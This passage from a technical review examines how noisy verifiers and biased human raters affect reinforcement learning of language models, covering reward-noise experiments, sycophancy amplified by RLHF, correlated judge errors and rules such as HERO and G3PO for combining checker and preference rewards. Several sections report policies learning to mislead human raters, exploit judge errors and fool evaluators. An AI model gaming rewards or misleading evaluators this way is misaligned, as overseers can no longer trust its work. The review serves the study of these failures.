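| Study | Error | Model and task | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | All rewards reversed on 40% of questions | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 3.8 |
| Plesner and colleagues | All test results for a group reversed 20% of the time | Qwen3 8B, short Python programs | Under 1 |
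| Plesner and colleagues | All test results reversed for 10% of individual outputs | Qwen3 8B, short Python programs | 3.6 |
| Zhu and Kang | Every answer key replaced by a wrong answer from the model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 9.0 |
| Zhu and Kang | Human mistakes in 62% of reference answers | Five models, database queries | 5.7 to 12.1 |

The best-known evidence that training can tolerate a checker's errors comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). With rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, the model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. J was only 0.2, which fits the theory that a small positive J is enough for learning. With rewards reversed for 50% of the questions, J was zero and the model did not learn.

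This result is less impressive than it looks. Lv and colleagues also trained the same model by rewarding phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking any answers, and it reached over 70%. Most of the improvement therefore did not require accurate verdicts, and errors in the verdicts could reduce the score only by the few points that did.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) shows why reversing every reward in a group is a mild form of noise. If each reward *r* in the group becomes 1 − *r*, every advantage keeps its size and changes sign. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is (1 − 2*p*) times the correct one, so it keeps the correct sign when *p* is below one half.

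Reversing the rewards of individual outputs changes which ones stand out in their group. If all eight outputs in a group are correct, reversing every reward leaves the rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from that group. Reversing just one gives that output an advantage of −2.65, even though it is as correct as the others. These errors should average out over many groups, but they add a lot of noise to training.

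The losses reported in Plesner and colleagues' study are rough estimates. With 20% of groups reversed, the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and they tested individual reversals with only two runs on this model. They also drew new errors each time a problem came up, whereas a checker with a blind spot would make the same mistake every time, so the experiment doesn't fully support the claim in their title.

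Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied errors that repeat. They started with a dataset others had used to argue that training works almost as well with entirely wrong answer keys. In a sample of 20 supposedly wrong answers, 8 were correct. After a fuller check, they removed 16.4% of the dataset. The original answer keys had been incomplete, or the checker had failed to recognize equivalent answers. The same faults make answer checkers reject correct answers.

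A model trained on wrong answer keys scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys, and no higher than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Across several benchmarks, scores fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were.

The wrong keys did harm because they came from the model's own mistakes. The model already tended to give these answers, so it earned rewards easily, on average two and a half times as much as with correct keys. It also explored less and wrote shorter answers. A wrong key that matches the model's habits encourages the same mistake each time, whereas reversing the rewards on a question encourages wrong answers of every kind, which may have little in common.

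Errors of this kind did less harm in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which replaced correct keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Performance stayed close to normal in most settings with up to 30% of the keys wrong. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science even at 70%, but results got worse from 50% for Llama models on those subjects and for Qwen models on less familiar graph puzzles.

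This disagreement is partly about wording, since a loss of two or three points can count as "close" in one study and "destructive" in another. Rahman and colleagues also trained only on problems that the model solved some of the time, which gave it a correct alternative to build on. Some of the answer keys they counted as wrong may also have been right, because an answer that a model often gives and a checker rejects could easily be correct but written in an unexpected form. None of this fully explains the tolerance at 70%.

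They attribute the difference between models to earlier training. Llama fitted wrong keys almost as fast as correct ones, often with reasoning that did not support its answers. After they gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model extra training on mathematical text and worked solutions, it learned even with 70% of the keys wrong. Lv and colleagues' method shows a similar contrast. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions reversed, although J was still 0.4.

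### Whether more compute makes up for errors

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether extra compute could cancel out noise by adding random errors and increasing the number of outputs per prompt. The gap in accuracy remained, and each increase in compute helped much less than the one before. This suggests that noise does more than slow learning.

This doesn't quite refute Rad and colleagues. More outputs per prompt make the average advantage more precise but don't remove the factor J from it, and the theory's clearest prediction is about training for more steps. Still, developers have limited budgets, so a delay is a loss if it lasts longer than the budget. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a fixed number of passes through the data and a drift penalty,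 but not the usual cap on update size. Restoring the cap recovered about 6 points in a short test.

Zhu and Kang also tried five modified training algorithms with half of the answer keys wrong. None matched the accuracy reached with correct keys, not even a gradient correction that was given the true error rate.

### Gains from random rewards

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model improved when trained with random rewards, although such rewards contain no information about correctness, so J is zero and the model should not improve. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

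One of three competing explanations is that the cap on update size may favour outputs the model already tends to produce. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in code, which presumably helps on these problems, so even random rewards could improve its results by making it use code more often.

A second explanation is that the model had seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. On a benchmark the models could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

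The third explanation is that strong models in general can improve under random rewards. Its supporters calculate that the bias from the cap is too small to matter, and they report gains on models outside the Qwen family.

Memorization best explains why the gains faded on a newer test, but it doesn't easily account for gains on other models unless the test was in their training data too. Differences in prompts, caps and models make the experiments hard to compare, so more than one explanation may be right. A developer who wants to know whether a model is learning anything from a checker can run the same training with random rewards, or with rewards for format alone, and compare the results on problems newer than the model.

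### How far the evidence reaches

In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model. The policies rarely exceed 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Relying so heavily on Qwen is a serious weakness, given how differently Qwen and Llama respond to the same errors. Any result for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 may also partly reflect memorization.

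Zhu and Kang took 600 training questions that ask for a query in the database language SQL and corrected the reference answers to 372 of them. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and the corrected versions. Every model did better with the corrected answers. The errors were ordinary human mistakes, so this result is probably a better guide than the experiments with planted errors to how much bad reference answers harm training in practice.

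Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of agents that work through long tasks under an imperfect checker. The audits of coding tasks show that tests often reject good patches and accept bad ones, but nobody has measured how much these errors hurt the performance of a coding agent trained with those tests.

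## What a model learns when raters err, and when both sources err

Raters make both random and systematic mistakes. A rater who clicks the wrong button adds noise, which mostly averages out over many ratings. A rater who is short of time and gives long, confident or agreeable answers the benefit of the doubt makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly, and other raters probably make it too. A reward model trained on their ratings learns to overrate such answers, and the policy can then learn to produce them.

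### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer an answer that agrees with it over one that corrects it 60% of the time. The usual reward model fits this preference by scoring the agreeing answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If this gap is the same for every pair, and training fully optimizes the reward minus the drift penalty, the policy ends up with

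$$\frac{\pi(\text{agree})}{\pi(\text{disagree})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{agree})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{disagree})}\; e^{0.41/\beta}$$

A policy that starts out agreeing 10% of the time will agree 14% of the time if β is 1, but 87% of the time if β is 0.1. A weak drift penalty can therefore turn a mild preference among raters into the policy's normal behaviour.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general version. Weak optimization makes agreement with false beliefs more common if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can be enough to cause the increase. If the starting policy almost never agrees with false beliefs, there is very little agreement to amplify.

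They also tested public reward models on factual questions that included a user's mistaken opinion. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement, and picking from more answers increased it further. On the other questions, it reduced agreement. Although these reward models scored corrections higher on most questions, a policy trained on them could still learn to agree with users' mistakes on the rest.

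Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the misconception.

Raters favor longer answers only slightly. In a dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, the preferred answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. *Cheems* (2025) found that annotators tended to prefer the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate but the shorter one when it was large. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer would match about 57% of human choices in two datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. It also cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies such slight preferences.

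Reward models can have stronger biases than that. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. But some recent reward models overcorrect and penalize length, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026). Correcting for length alone may not help much, since the policy may increase agreement or expressed confidence instead, according to *Reward Bias Substitution*.

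### Why habits do more harm than slips

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared random mistakes with mistakes that follow a rule. They took one set of answers to maths problems, changed some of the rewards, and calculated the cosine between the policy update each change would produce and the update from correct rewards. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means the changed update points away from the correct one.

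| Share of rewards changed | Cosine, changed at random | Cosine, changed according to length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The values slightly above 1 are due to sampling error. The length rule rejected the longest correct answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones. Random changes largely cancel out over a batch because they push the policy in different directions on different prompts, but changes based on length push it the same way on every prompt, so a larger batch doesn't remove their effect.

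A habit shared by many raters should act more like the length rule than like random noise, though perhaps less severely. An ordinary reward model in the same test had a cosine of 0.98, so its biases had done little damage at that point. The test measured single updates to an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model, and a small deviation could still add up over a long training run.

Hiring more raters reduces random noise, but it won't remove a bias they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction, though this is still only a hypothesis.

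### When approval rises and correctness does not

In the best-known test with real raters, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they used a reward model trained on human ratings of similar answers and, in a separate run, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed two simple tests, which imitated those raters had written in a pilot study.

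The researchers then gave 35 people up to three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students up to ten minutes to judge each program. The students could write and run their own tests. None of the raters knew whether an output came from before or after training. The researchers knew the correct verdict in every case.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' false positive rate, before → after | Raters' overall error rate, before → after |
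|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three runs. The false positive rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed cannot explain the increase in those rates. Raters didn't put in less effort on the later outputs either. On the questions, which had only two possible answers, raters of the first model ended up wrong more than half the time.

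When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and raters mistook wrong outputs for correct ones far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The models were small and the raters had only minutes, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current models or to experts with more time.

Training on a flawed reward can also bring real improvement. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language models judged medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. As the reward rose, the policy both improved and exploited more of the judge's errors. Gupta and Joshi report that when a weak judge graded answers to medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the policy had not met grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

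### Requiring both verdicts, or either

If raters and checkers both make mistakes, a developer might reward only the outputs that both accept. In the earlier batch of 1,000 outputs, where raters and checkers err independently, both accept 459 of the 600 correct outputs and 8 of the 400 wrong ones. At least one accepts 591 of the correct outputs and 112 of the wrong ones.

| What earns a reward | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | J |
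|---|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Both accept | 76.5% | 2% | 0.745 |
| Either accepts | 98.5% | 28% | 0.705 |

Requiring both the rater and the checker to accept an output removes four fifths of the checker's false positives, but J still falls because 141 correct outputs now go unrewarded instead of 60. If errors are random and the aim is the largest gap in average reward between correct and wrong outputs, the checker alone is the best of the three.

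GRPO, however, divides this gap by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can change the ranking. In a large group, the average advantage of correct outputs exceeds that of wrong ones by these amounts:

| What earns a reward | 10% of outputs correct | 60% correct | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts | 2.08 | 1.62 | 2.08 |
| Both accept | 2.55 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Either accepts | 1.48 | 1.54 | 2.52 |

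On hard prompts, most outputs are wrong, so avoiding false positives matters most and the strict rule gives the strongest signal. When 10% of outputs are correct, half of the outputs that the checker alone rewards are wrong, compared with about 19% under the strict rule. On easy prompts, avoiding false negatives matters more, and the lenient rule gives the strongest signal.

The strict rule also makes sense if the policy could learn to exploit the checker's false positives, since J does not predict the damage from those. Losing some correct outputs may then be a reasonable tradeoff. But the rule works only if the raters reject the outputs that the checker wrongly accepts.

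If the two sources share 30 false positives instead of 8, the strict rule accepts 7.5% of wrong outputs and its J falls to 0.69. The developer then gains very little from paying for a second verdict on every output, because about 6.1% of the outputs the rule rewards are wrong, compared with 6.9% for the checker alone, and the rule still rejects almost a quarter of the correct outputs.

The lenient rule's J rises from 0.705 to 0.76, even though neither source has improved. The number of outputs that both sources accept plus the number that at least one accepts always equals the checker's acceptances plus the raters'. The J values of the strict and lenient rules therefore add up to 1.45, the sum of the two sources' own J values (0.80 and 0.65), and shared false positives lower the strict rule's J as much as they raise the lenient rule's. This rise is a poor reason to choose the lenient rule,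 which still rewards 90 of the 400 wrong outputs.

### Why training favours shared errors

The reward for a wrong output depends on which source it fools and on how the developer combines the verdicts.

| Who accepts the wrong output | Reward if both must accept | Average of the two verdicts | Reward if either may accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the checker | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Only the raters | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
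| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the rater and the checker must both accept an output, or if the reward is the average of their verdicts, a wrong output that only one accepts earns less than a correct output that both accept. Training therefore tends to remove such errors. Picking one source at random for each prompt has the same effect on average as averaging the verdicts. A wrong output that both accept earns full reward under any of these rules, so the reward does not discourage it. If acceptance by either source is enough, a wrong output earns full reward whether one source accepts it or both do.

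Shared errors then make up a growing part of the remaining mistakes, but they may still be rare. Whether they replace correct answers probably depends on how easily the policy learns them and how often it produces them at the start of training, as with the trigger phrases that Egashira and colleagues planted in a checker.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze the same problem for judges that give numerical scores. Suppose each of *m* judges makes an error *c* + *u*, where *c* is common to all of them and *u* is independent for each. Then

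$$\text{Var}(\text{error of the average}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{m}$$

Adding judges shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. Picking the best-scoring of many answers favours those with a high *c*, and reinforcement learning puts similar pressure on the policy. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) had already found in *Helping or Herding?* that averaging several reward models reduces such exploitation but doesn't end it, because the models make similar errors.

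### Where shared errors come from

Human raters and automated checkers can make the same mistakes because people write the checkers and because both may rely on the same sources. A programmer who writes tests for a sorting function may forget the empty list, and so may a reviewer who reads the code later. A historian checking a claim may trust the same mistaken website that the retrieval checker found. Raters and checkers can also both misjudge an output because it is difficult, even if they share no oversight or source.

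The programming run by Wen and colleagues shows how a weakness shared by tests and people can affect training. The two simple tests agreed with raters' verdicts almost as well as raters agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63, respectively). The policy was rewarded only for passing the tests, but its wrong programs also fooled raters more often. This happened even though the raters wrote their own tests, so a human review after training would not have been a very independent check on the reward.

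Raters may also see the checker's verdict before giving their own. Suppose they copy it 30% of the time in the original batch and otherwise judge as before. Their false positive rate falls from 20% to 17%, because the checker is more accurate than they are, and the conflict rate falls from 23.6% to 16.5%. These drops are misleading, because the raters now catch only about 22 of the checker's 40 false positives instead of 32, and the number of shared false positives rises from 8 to about 18. There seems to be no study of how often raters defer to checkers during training, but blind rating avoids the problem.

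Model judges often resemble one another, which matters when a language model does the checking and a reward model stands in for raters. A common estimate of how many independent judges a panel is worth is

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had a correlation of 0.39 and were worth about 2.2.

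Choosing a better judge, or one from another company, may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found especially strong dependence among accurate frontier judges, including those from different providers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of model judge. Some of these may not be true errors, but departures from conventions that the human raters never wrote down.

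Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how this can affect a trained policy. They trained small judges to imitate a larger one, then policies against the small judges. Policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring also scored very well with the larger judge, but they did so by producing outputs that misled it. The same outputs misled GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, where an 8-billion-parameter policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time in creative writing. A developer who used either the larger judge or GPT-4.1 as a second opinion would have seen agreement and high scores. The small judges' agreement with the larger one before training did not reliably predict how the policies would turn out.

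### When conflicts become rarer

A falling conflict rate could mean that the policy is improving or that shared errors are spreading. For example, the policy might get 90% of outputs right while both sources keep their error rates. Alternatively, half of its outputs might contain a new error that fools both sources, while the other half resemble the original batch.

| | Original batch | Policy improves | Shared error spreads |
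|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 60% | 90% | 30% |
| Conflicts | 23.6% | 22.4% | 11.8% |
| Outputs both accept | 46.7% | 69.1% | 73.4% |

The conflict rate and the acceptance rate both look better in the future where correctness has halved. Real improvement barely changes the conflict rate here, because the two sources disagree on 22% of correct outputs and 26% of wrong ones. A change in the share of correct outputs alone can't bring the conflict rate below 22%, so a fall below that level means that at least one source's errors have changed or that the two sources' errors now overlap more.

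That change may be harmless. The policy may have learned to put answers in a format the checker can read, or to write code that reviewers find easier to follow. Raters may have received better instructions, or they may have started copying the checker. The conflict rate alone does not show which of these happened.

Afrin and Shihab prove a similar limit for numerical scores. If two judges both give an answer 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and both judges overrated it by 3 points. The scores are the same in either case, so comparing them can't reveal the error. Asking a model judge the same question in several ways can expose some errors without outside information, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a shared error leaves no contradiction to find if the judges make it consistently. To detect such errors, someone has to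 obtain reference judgments of outputs that both sources accept.

Including even a small amount of reward based on known answers can help. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained policies using rewards based on language models' answers to questions such as "Is the answer correct?" After long training, the policy learned to fool the evaluator, but adding a small reward based on known answers stabilized training.

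### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to vary the errors of both raters and a checker within one training run. The claims here about the effects of shared errors therefore rest on arithmetic, theory and studies of one source at a time.

A few studies come close. Plesner and colleagues made errors coincide across the tests for one program, or across all the programs in a group, but every error came from a single checker. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues studied reward models, rule-based rewards and model judges, but in separate experiments (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Gupta and Joshi found two studies of methods for combining judges with correlated errors, but neither tested its method in reinforcement learning.

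A direct test would keep both sources' error rates fixed, raise the number of shared false positives from 8 to 30 per 1,000 outputs, and compare the trained policies on problems with known answers. The shared errors would need to include some that the policy can learn to produce, because random ones would probably just slow learning.

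## Combining the two signals in one reward

When every output has both a checker's verdict and a preference score, the developer needs a rule for combining them into one reward. Existing rules differ mainly in how far they let the checker's verdict override the preference score. In nearly all the published experiments, the "human" score comes from a learned model rather than new human ratings, and some of those models were not trained on human ratings at all.

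Suppose two outputs answer the same prompt. Output A passes the checker but has a preference score of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Output B fails the checker but has a preference score of 0.9.

### Adding the scores

The obvious rule is a weighted sum:

$$R = \alpha v + (1-\alpha)\,p$$

The two signals can be combined in the reward αv + (1 − α)p, where *v* is 1 if the output passes the checker and 0 if it fails, *p* is the preference score from 0 to 1, and α is the checker's weight. Suppose output A passes with a preference score of 0.2, and output B fails with a score of 0.9. A's reward is 0.2 + 0.8α and B's is 0.9 − 0.9α, so B gets a higher reward if α is below about 0.41. If α is above 0.5, every passing output gets a higher reward than every failing one.

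This arithmetic assumes that both scores run from 0 to 1, but many reward models produce numbers with no fixed range. *AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) added a reward model's score to the share of written rules that a language model judged an answer to satisfy. It first multiplied that share by 10 and subtracted 7.5, so that it roughly matched the reward model's scores. The subtraction has no effect under GRPO, because it shifts every output in the group equally. Another model had extracted the rules from preference data, so the reward was a sum of two preference scores. The model trained on this reward won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 on a chat benchmark that adjusts for length, against 16.8% for the best run without the rules. The model that checked the rules was also told to insist on concise answers, which probably helped.

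Increasing the checker's weight also does not always reduce the preference score's influence. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if all outputs pass or all fail, the preference score alone determines the advantages. For four passing outputs with preference scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, whether the checker's weight is 0 or 0.99.

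One alternative, GDPO, standardizes each score separately and then adds them. In a group containing only A and B, A gets +1 from the checker and −1 from the preference score, and B gets the reverse, so they tie. They would still tie if their preference scores were 0.50 and 0.51.

Two studies of training on math problems compared adding the two signals together with rules that give one signal priority over the other. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, proposed a rule called HERO and tested it on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, proposed the rule of that name and tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

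| Reward | Tao and colleagues: four standard benchmarks | Tao and colleagues: answers that are hard to verify | Pronesti and colleagues: seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score only | 56.4 | 57.2 | 36.4 |
| Checker only | 58.3 | 61.0 | 37.4 |
| Sum, mostly preference (α = 0.1 or 0.2) | 57.6 | 60.2 | 36.0 |
| Sum, equal weights | 58.7 | 61.4 | 37.5 |
| Sum, mostly checker (α = 0.9 or 0.8) | 55.9 | 60.4 | 39.5 |
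| GDPO | – | – | 37.6 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 | – |
| G3PO | – | – | 42.1 |

Adding the preference score at equal weight barely improved on the checker alone in either study. Giving the checker most of the weight helped in one study and hurt in the other, where a reward that was nine-tenths checker surprisingly did worse than the checker alone. This may be because even a small preference weight determines which responses get higher rewards when the checker gives every response in a group the same verdict, but it could also be noise.

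### Letting the type of prompt decide

A developer can avoid adding the scores by giving each prompt only one of them. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, did this in a system named HARMO:

$$R = \begin{cases} v & \text{if the answer is verifiable} \\ p & \text{if the question is open-ended} \end{cases}$$

A beats B if somebody has classed the prompt as verifiable, and B beats A otherwise.

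In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model that handles images and text was trained on 21,192 questions, about three quarters of which had checkable answers. Its average score on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 39.3% to 42.3% when a reward model scored every question, and to 45.1% when an automated checker scored the checkable questions and the reward model scored the rest.

This is decent evidence that a checker beats a reward model on questions with checkable answers. It is little evidence of whether the reward model helped on other questions, because the comparison doesn't include a run with the checker alone. When Gulhane and Indurthi replaced the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a tiny model that only measures similarity to a reference answer, the average was still 43.8%.

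Assigning signals by prompt type also decides every conflict in advance, so nobody sees the disagreement. When coding prompts count as verifiable, a tidy patch and an untidy one earn the same reward if both pass the checker, so the rule works badly for tasks with a specification gap. The scale of the scores can matter too. HARMO subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so prompts whose scores vary more will move the policy more.

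Peng and colleagues kept the preference score for every prompt and let a language model, the router, decide which correctness checks to add to it. Their RewardAgent computes

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

where *r*<sub>RM</sub> is the reward model's score, *A*ₓ is the set of checks chosen for prompt *x*, and *a*ᵢ is the result of check *i*. They set all the weights to 1, so this is a plain sum whose number of terms depends on the router. If the router picks the check that B fails, A wins by 1.2 to 0.9. If it picks none, B wins by 0.9 to 0.2.

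Routing mistakes greatly reduced accuracy with a weak model. With a small Llama model running most of the system, RewardAgent chose the better of two answers 52.9% of the time on a test of factual knowledge, hardly better than guessing. When the researchers selected the right check themselves, accuracy rose to 73.1%. With GPT-4o mini, the same change raised accuracy by only about two points.

Peng and colleagues then had the system pick the best and worst of eight answers to each of 20,000 instructions, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer the better ones. The model answered 54.8% of a set of trivia questions correctly before this training, 51.6% after training on pairs chosen by the reward model alone, and 55.3% when the checks were added. On pairs from an existing dataset, the checks helped less consistently, and scores were slightly lower on three of seven benchmarks. Both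 experiments used a fixed set of pairs, so we can't tell from them what a policy would do if it had many rounds to find the checks' weaknesses.

### Keeping preference scores inside bands

HERO uses the checker to decide which range an output's reward falls in, and the reward model to place it within that range:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -a + 2a\,s & \text{if the output fails} \\ (1-b) + 2b\,s & \text{if the output passes} \end{cases}$$

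Here *s* is the reward model's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 among outputs with the same verdict. For problems with easily checked answers, Tao and colleagues set *a* and *b* to 0.05. Failing outputs then get between −0.05 and 0.05 and passing ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so A gets a higher reward than B whatever their preference scores. This holds as long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1. With wider bands, a failing output could get a higher reward than a passing one.

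The bands were designed for a checker that rejects many correct answers. Tao and colleagues collected 750 answers to problems that are hard to verify. The best rule-based checker accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, a J of 0.68. At its best threshold, the reward model accepted 84.2% of the correct answers and 33.5% of the wrong ones, a J of 0.51. The outputs that fail the checker therefore include some correct answers, which the reward model can often identify. Consistent with this, most of the benefit came from grading the failing outputs. Grading only those, and giving every passing output the same reward, raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on the standard benchmarks and from 62.2% to 68.4% on the hard-to-verify problems.

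HERO's lead over the sums is smaller than it appears in the table, because HERO also puts extra weight on prompts where the reward model's scores vary widely, and a weighted sum could do that too. Without this feature, HERO scored 60.8% and 69.4%, still ahead of the equal sum's 58.7% and 61.4%. The large gain on awkward problems was also unusual. When Tao and colleagues trained on problems that the checker had trouble with, HERO scored 59.0% on the same test and the reward model alone scored 59.2%. A different 8-billion-parameter model, trained on easily checked problems, scored 28.4% on that test with HERO and 31.6% with the checker alone, though HERO improved its scores on most of the other tests.

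Narrow bands also don't limit the reward model's influence when every output in a group fails. In a group with two passes and two failures, the better pass gets an advantage of about 1.09. In a group of four failures with rewards spaced evenly across the band, the best-scored failure gets 1.34, because GRPO normalizes rewards within each group and so magnifies small differences. A wrong answer can therefore be reinforced more strongly than a correct answer to another prompt.

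That may be worth the risk, since the model would learn nothing from such a group under a checker-only reward, but it requires a good reward model. When Tao and colleagues trained on the reward model's scores alone, using problems the checker had trouble with, the average reward-model score rose from below 5 to above 40 within about 150 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% to zero. Training with the same reward model on easily checked problems caused no collapse.

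The reward model in these runs was trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers, so it was closer to a second, more lenient checker than to a model of human preferences.

### Strict priority

G3PO ranks the outputs in a group by the checker's verdict and uses the preference score only to order outputs with the same verdict. It then spaces the advantages evenly:

$$A_i = 2 - (\bar\rho_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

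*G* is the number of outputs, and ρ̄ᵢ is the rank of output *i*, counting from 1 at the top. Tied outputs each get the average of their ranks. In a group of two, A gets +2 and B gets −2.

This rule handles some specification gaps well. Suppose a group has a tidy working patch, an untidy working patch and two equally bad broken ones. Their advantages are +2, +0.67, −1.33 and −1.33. The untidy patch ranks below the tidy one but above the broken ones, which is probably how a maintainer would order them.

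Spacing the preference scores evenly has a drawback, though, when few outputs pass. In the next table, one output in a group of eight passes, and the other seven have evenly spaced scores.

| Output | Advantage, checker only | Advantage, HERO | Advantage, G3PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that passes | +2.65 | +2.63 | +2.00 |
| Best-scored failure | −0.38 | −0.22 | +1.43 |
| Worst-scored failure | −0.38 | −0.53 | −2.00 |

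When only one of eight outputs passes the checker, G3PO gives three of the seven failures a positive advantage, so the policy learns to produce more outputs like them. When seven of the eight pass, three correct outputs get a negative advantage. Ranking by the checker's result first therefore doesn't ensure that the policy learns to produce more of the outputs that pass. HERO avoids this in groups with both passes and failures because it leaves a wide gap between the reward bands for the two.

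Pronesti and colleagues attribute G3PO's 42.1%, against 39.5% for the best weighted sum, to the checker's strict priority. That can't be the whole explanation, because a weighted sum can rank responses in exactly the same order as G3PO. If preference scores run from 0 to 1, giving the checker a weight of 0.8 puts every pass above every failure and sorts each group by preference. The difference of 2.6 points must come from how the two rules space the advantages, or from chance, since each mathematics result comes from a single training run. Neither study tested the other's rule.

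G3PO also beat the checker alone on multiple-choice medical questions (65.2% to 62.7%) and on judging the risk of bias in clinical trials (59.5% to 57.7%), but Pronesti and colleagues did not test weighted sums on those tasks.

Training runs of three times the usual length on one dataset tested whether the policy would exploit the preference score. With an equal sum of the two signals, the average preference score rose from 0.65 to 0.91, answers became 2.4 times as long and accuracy fell by 1.6 points, from 76.4%. With G3PO, the preference score rose from 0.64 to 0.77, answers became 1.9 times as long and accuracy fell by half a point, from 78.1%. G3PO's strict priority seems to have limited the damage without stopping the exploitation. The differences in accuracy are small enough that another run could change them.

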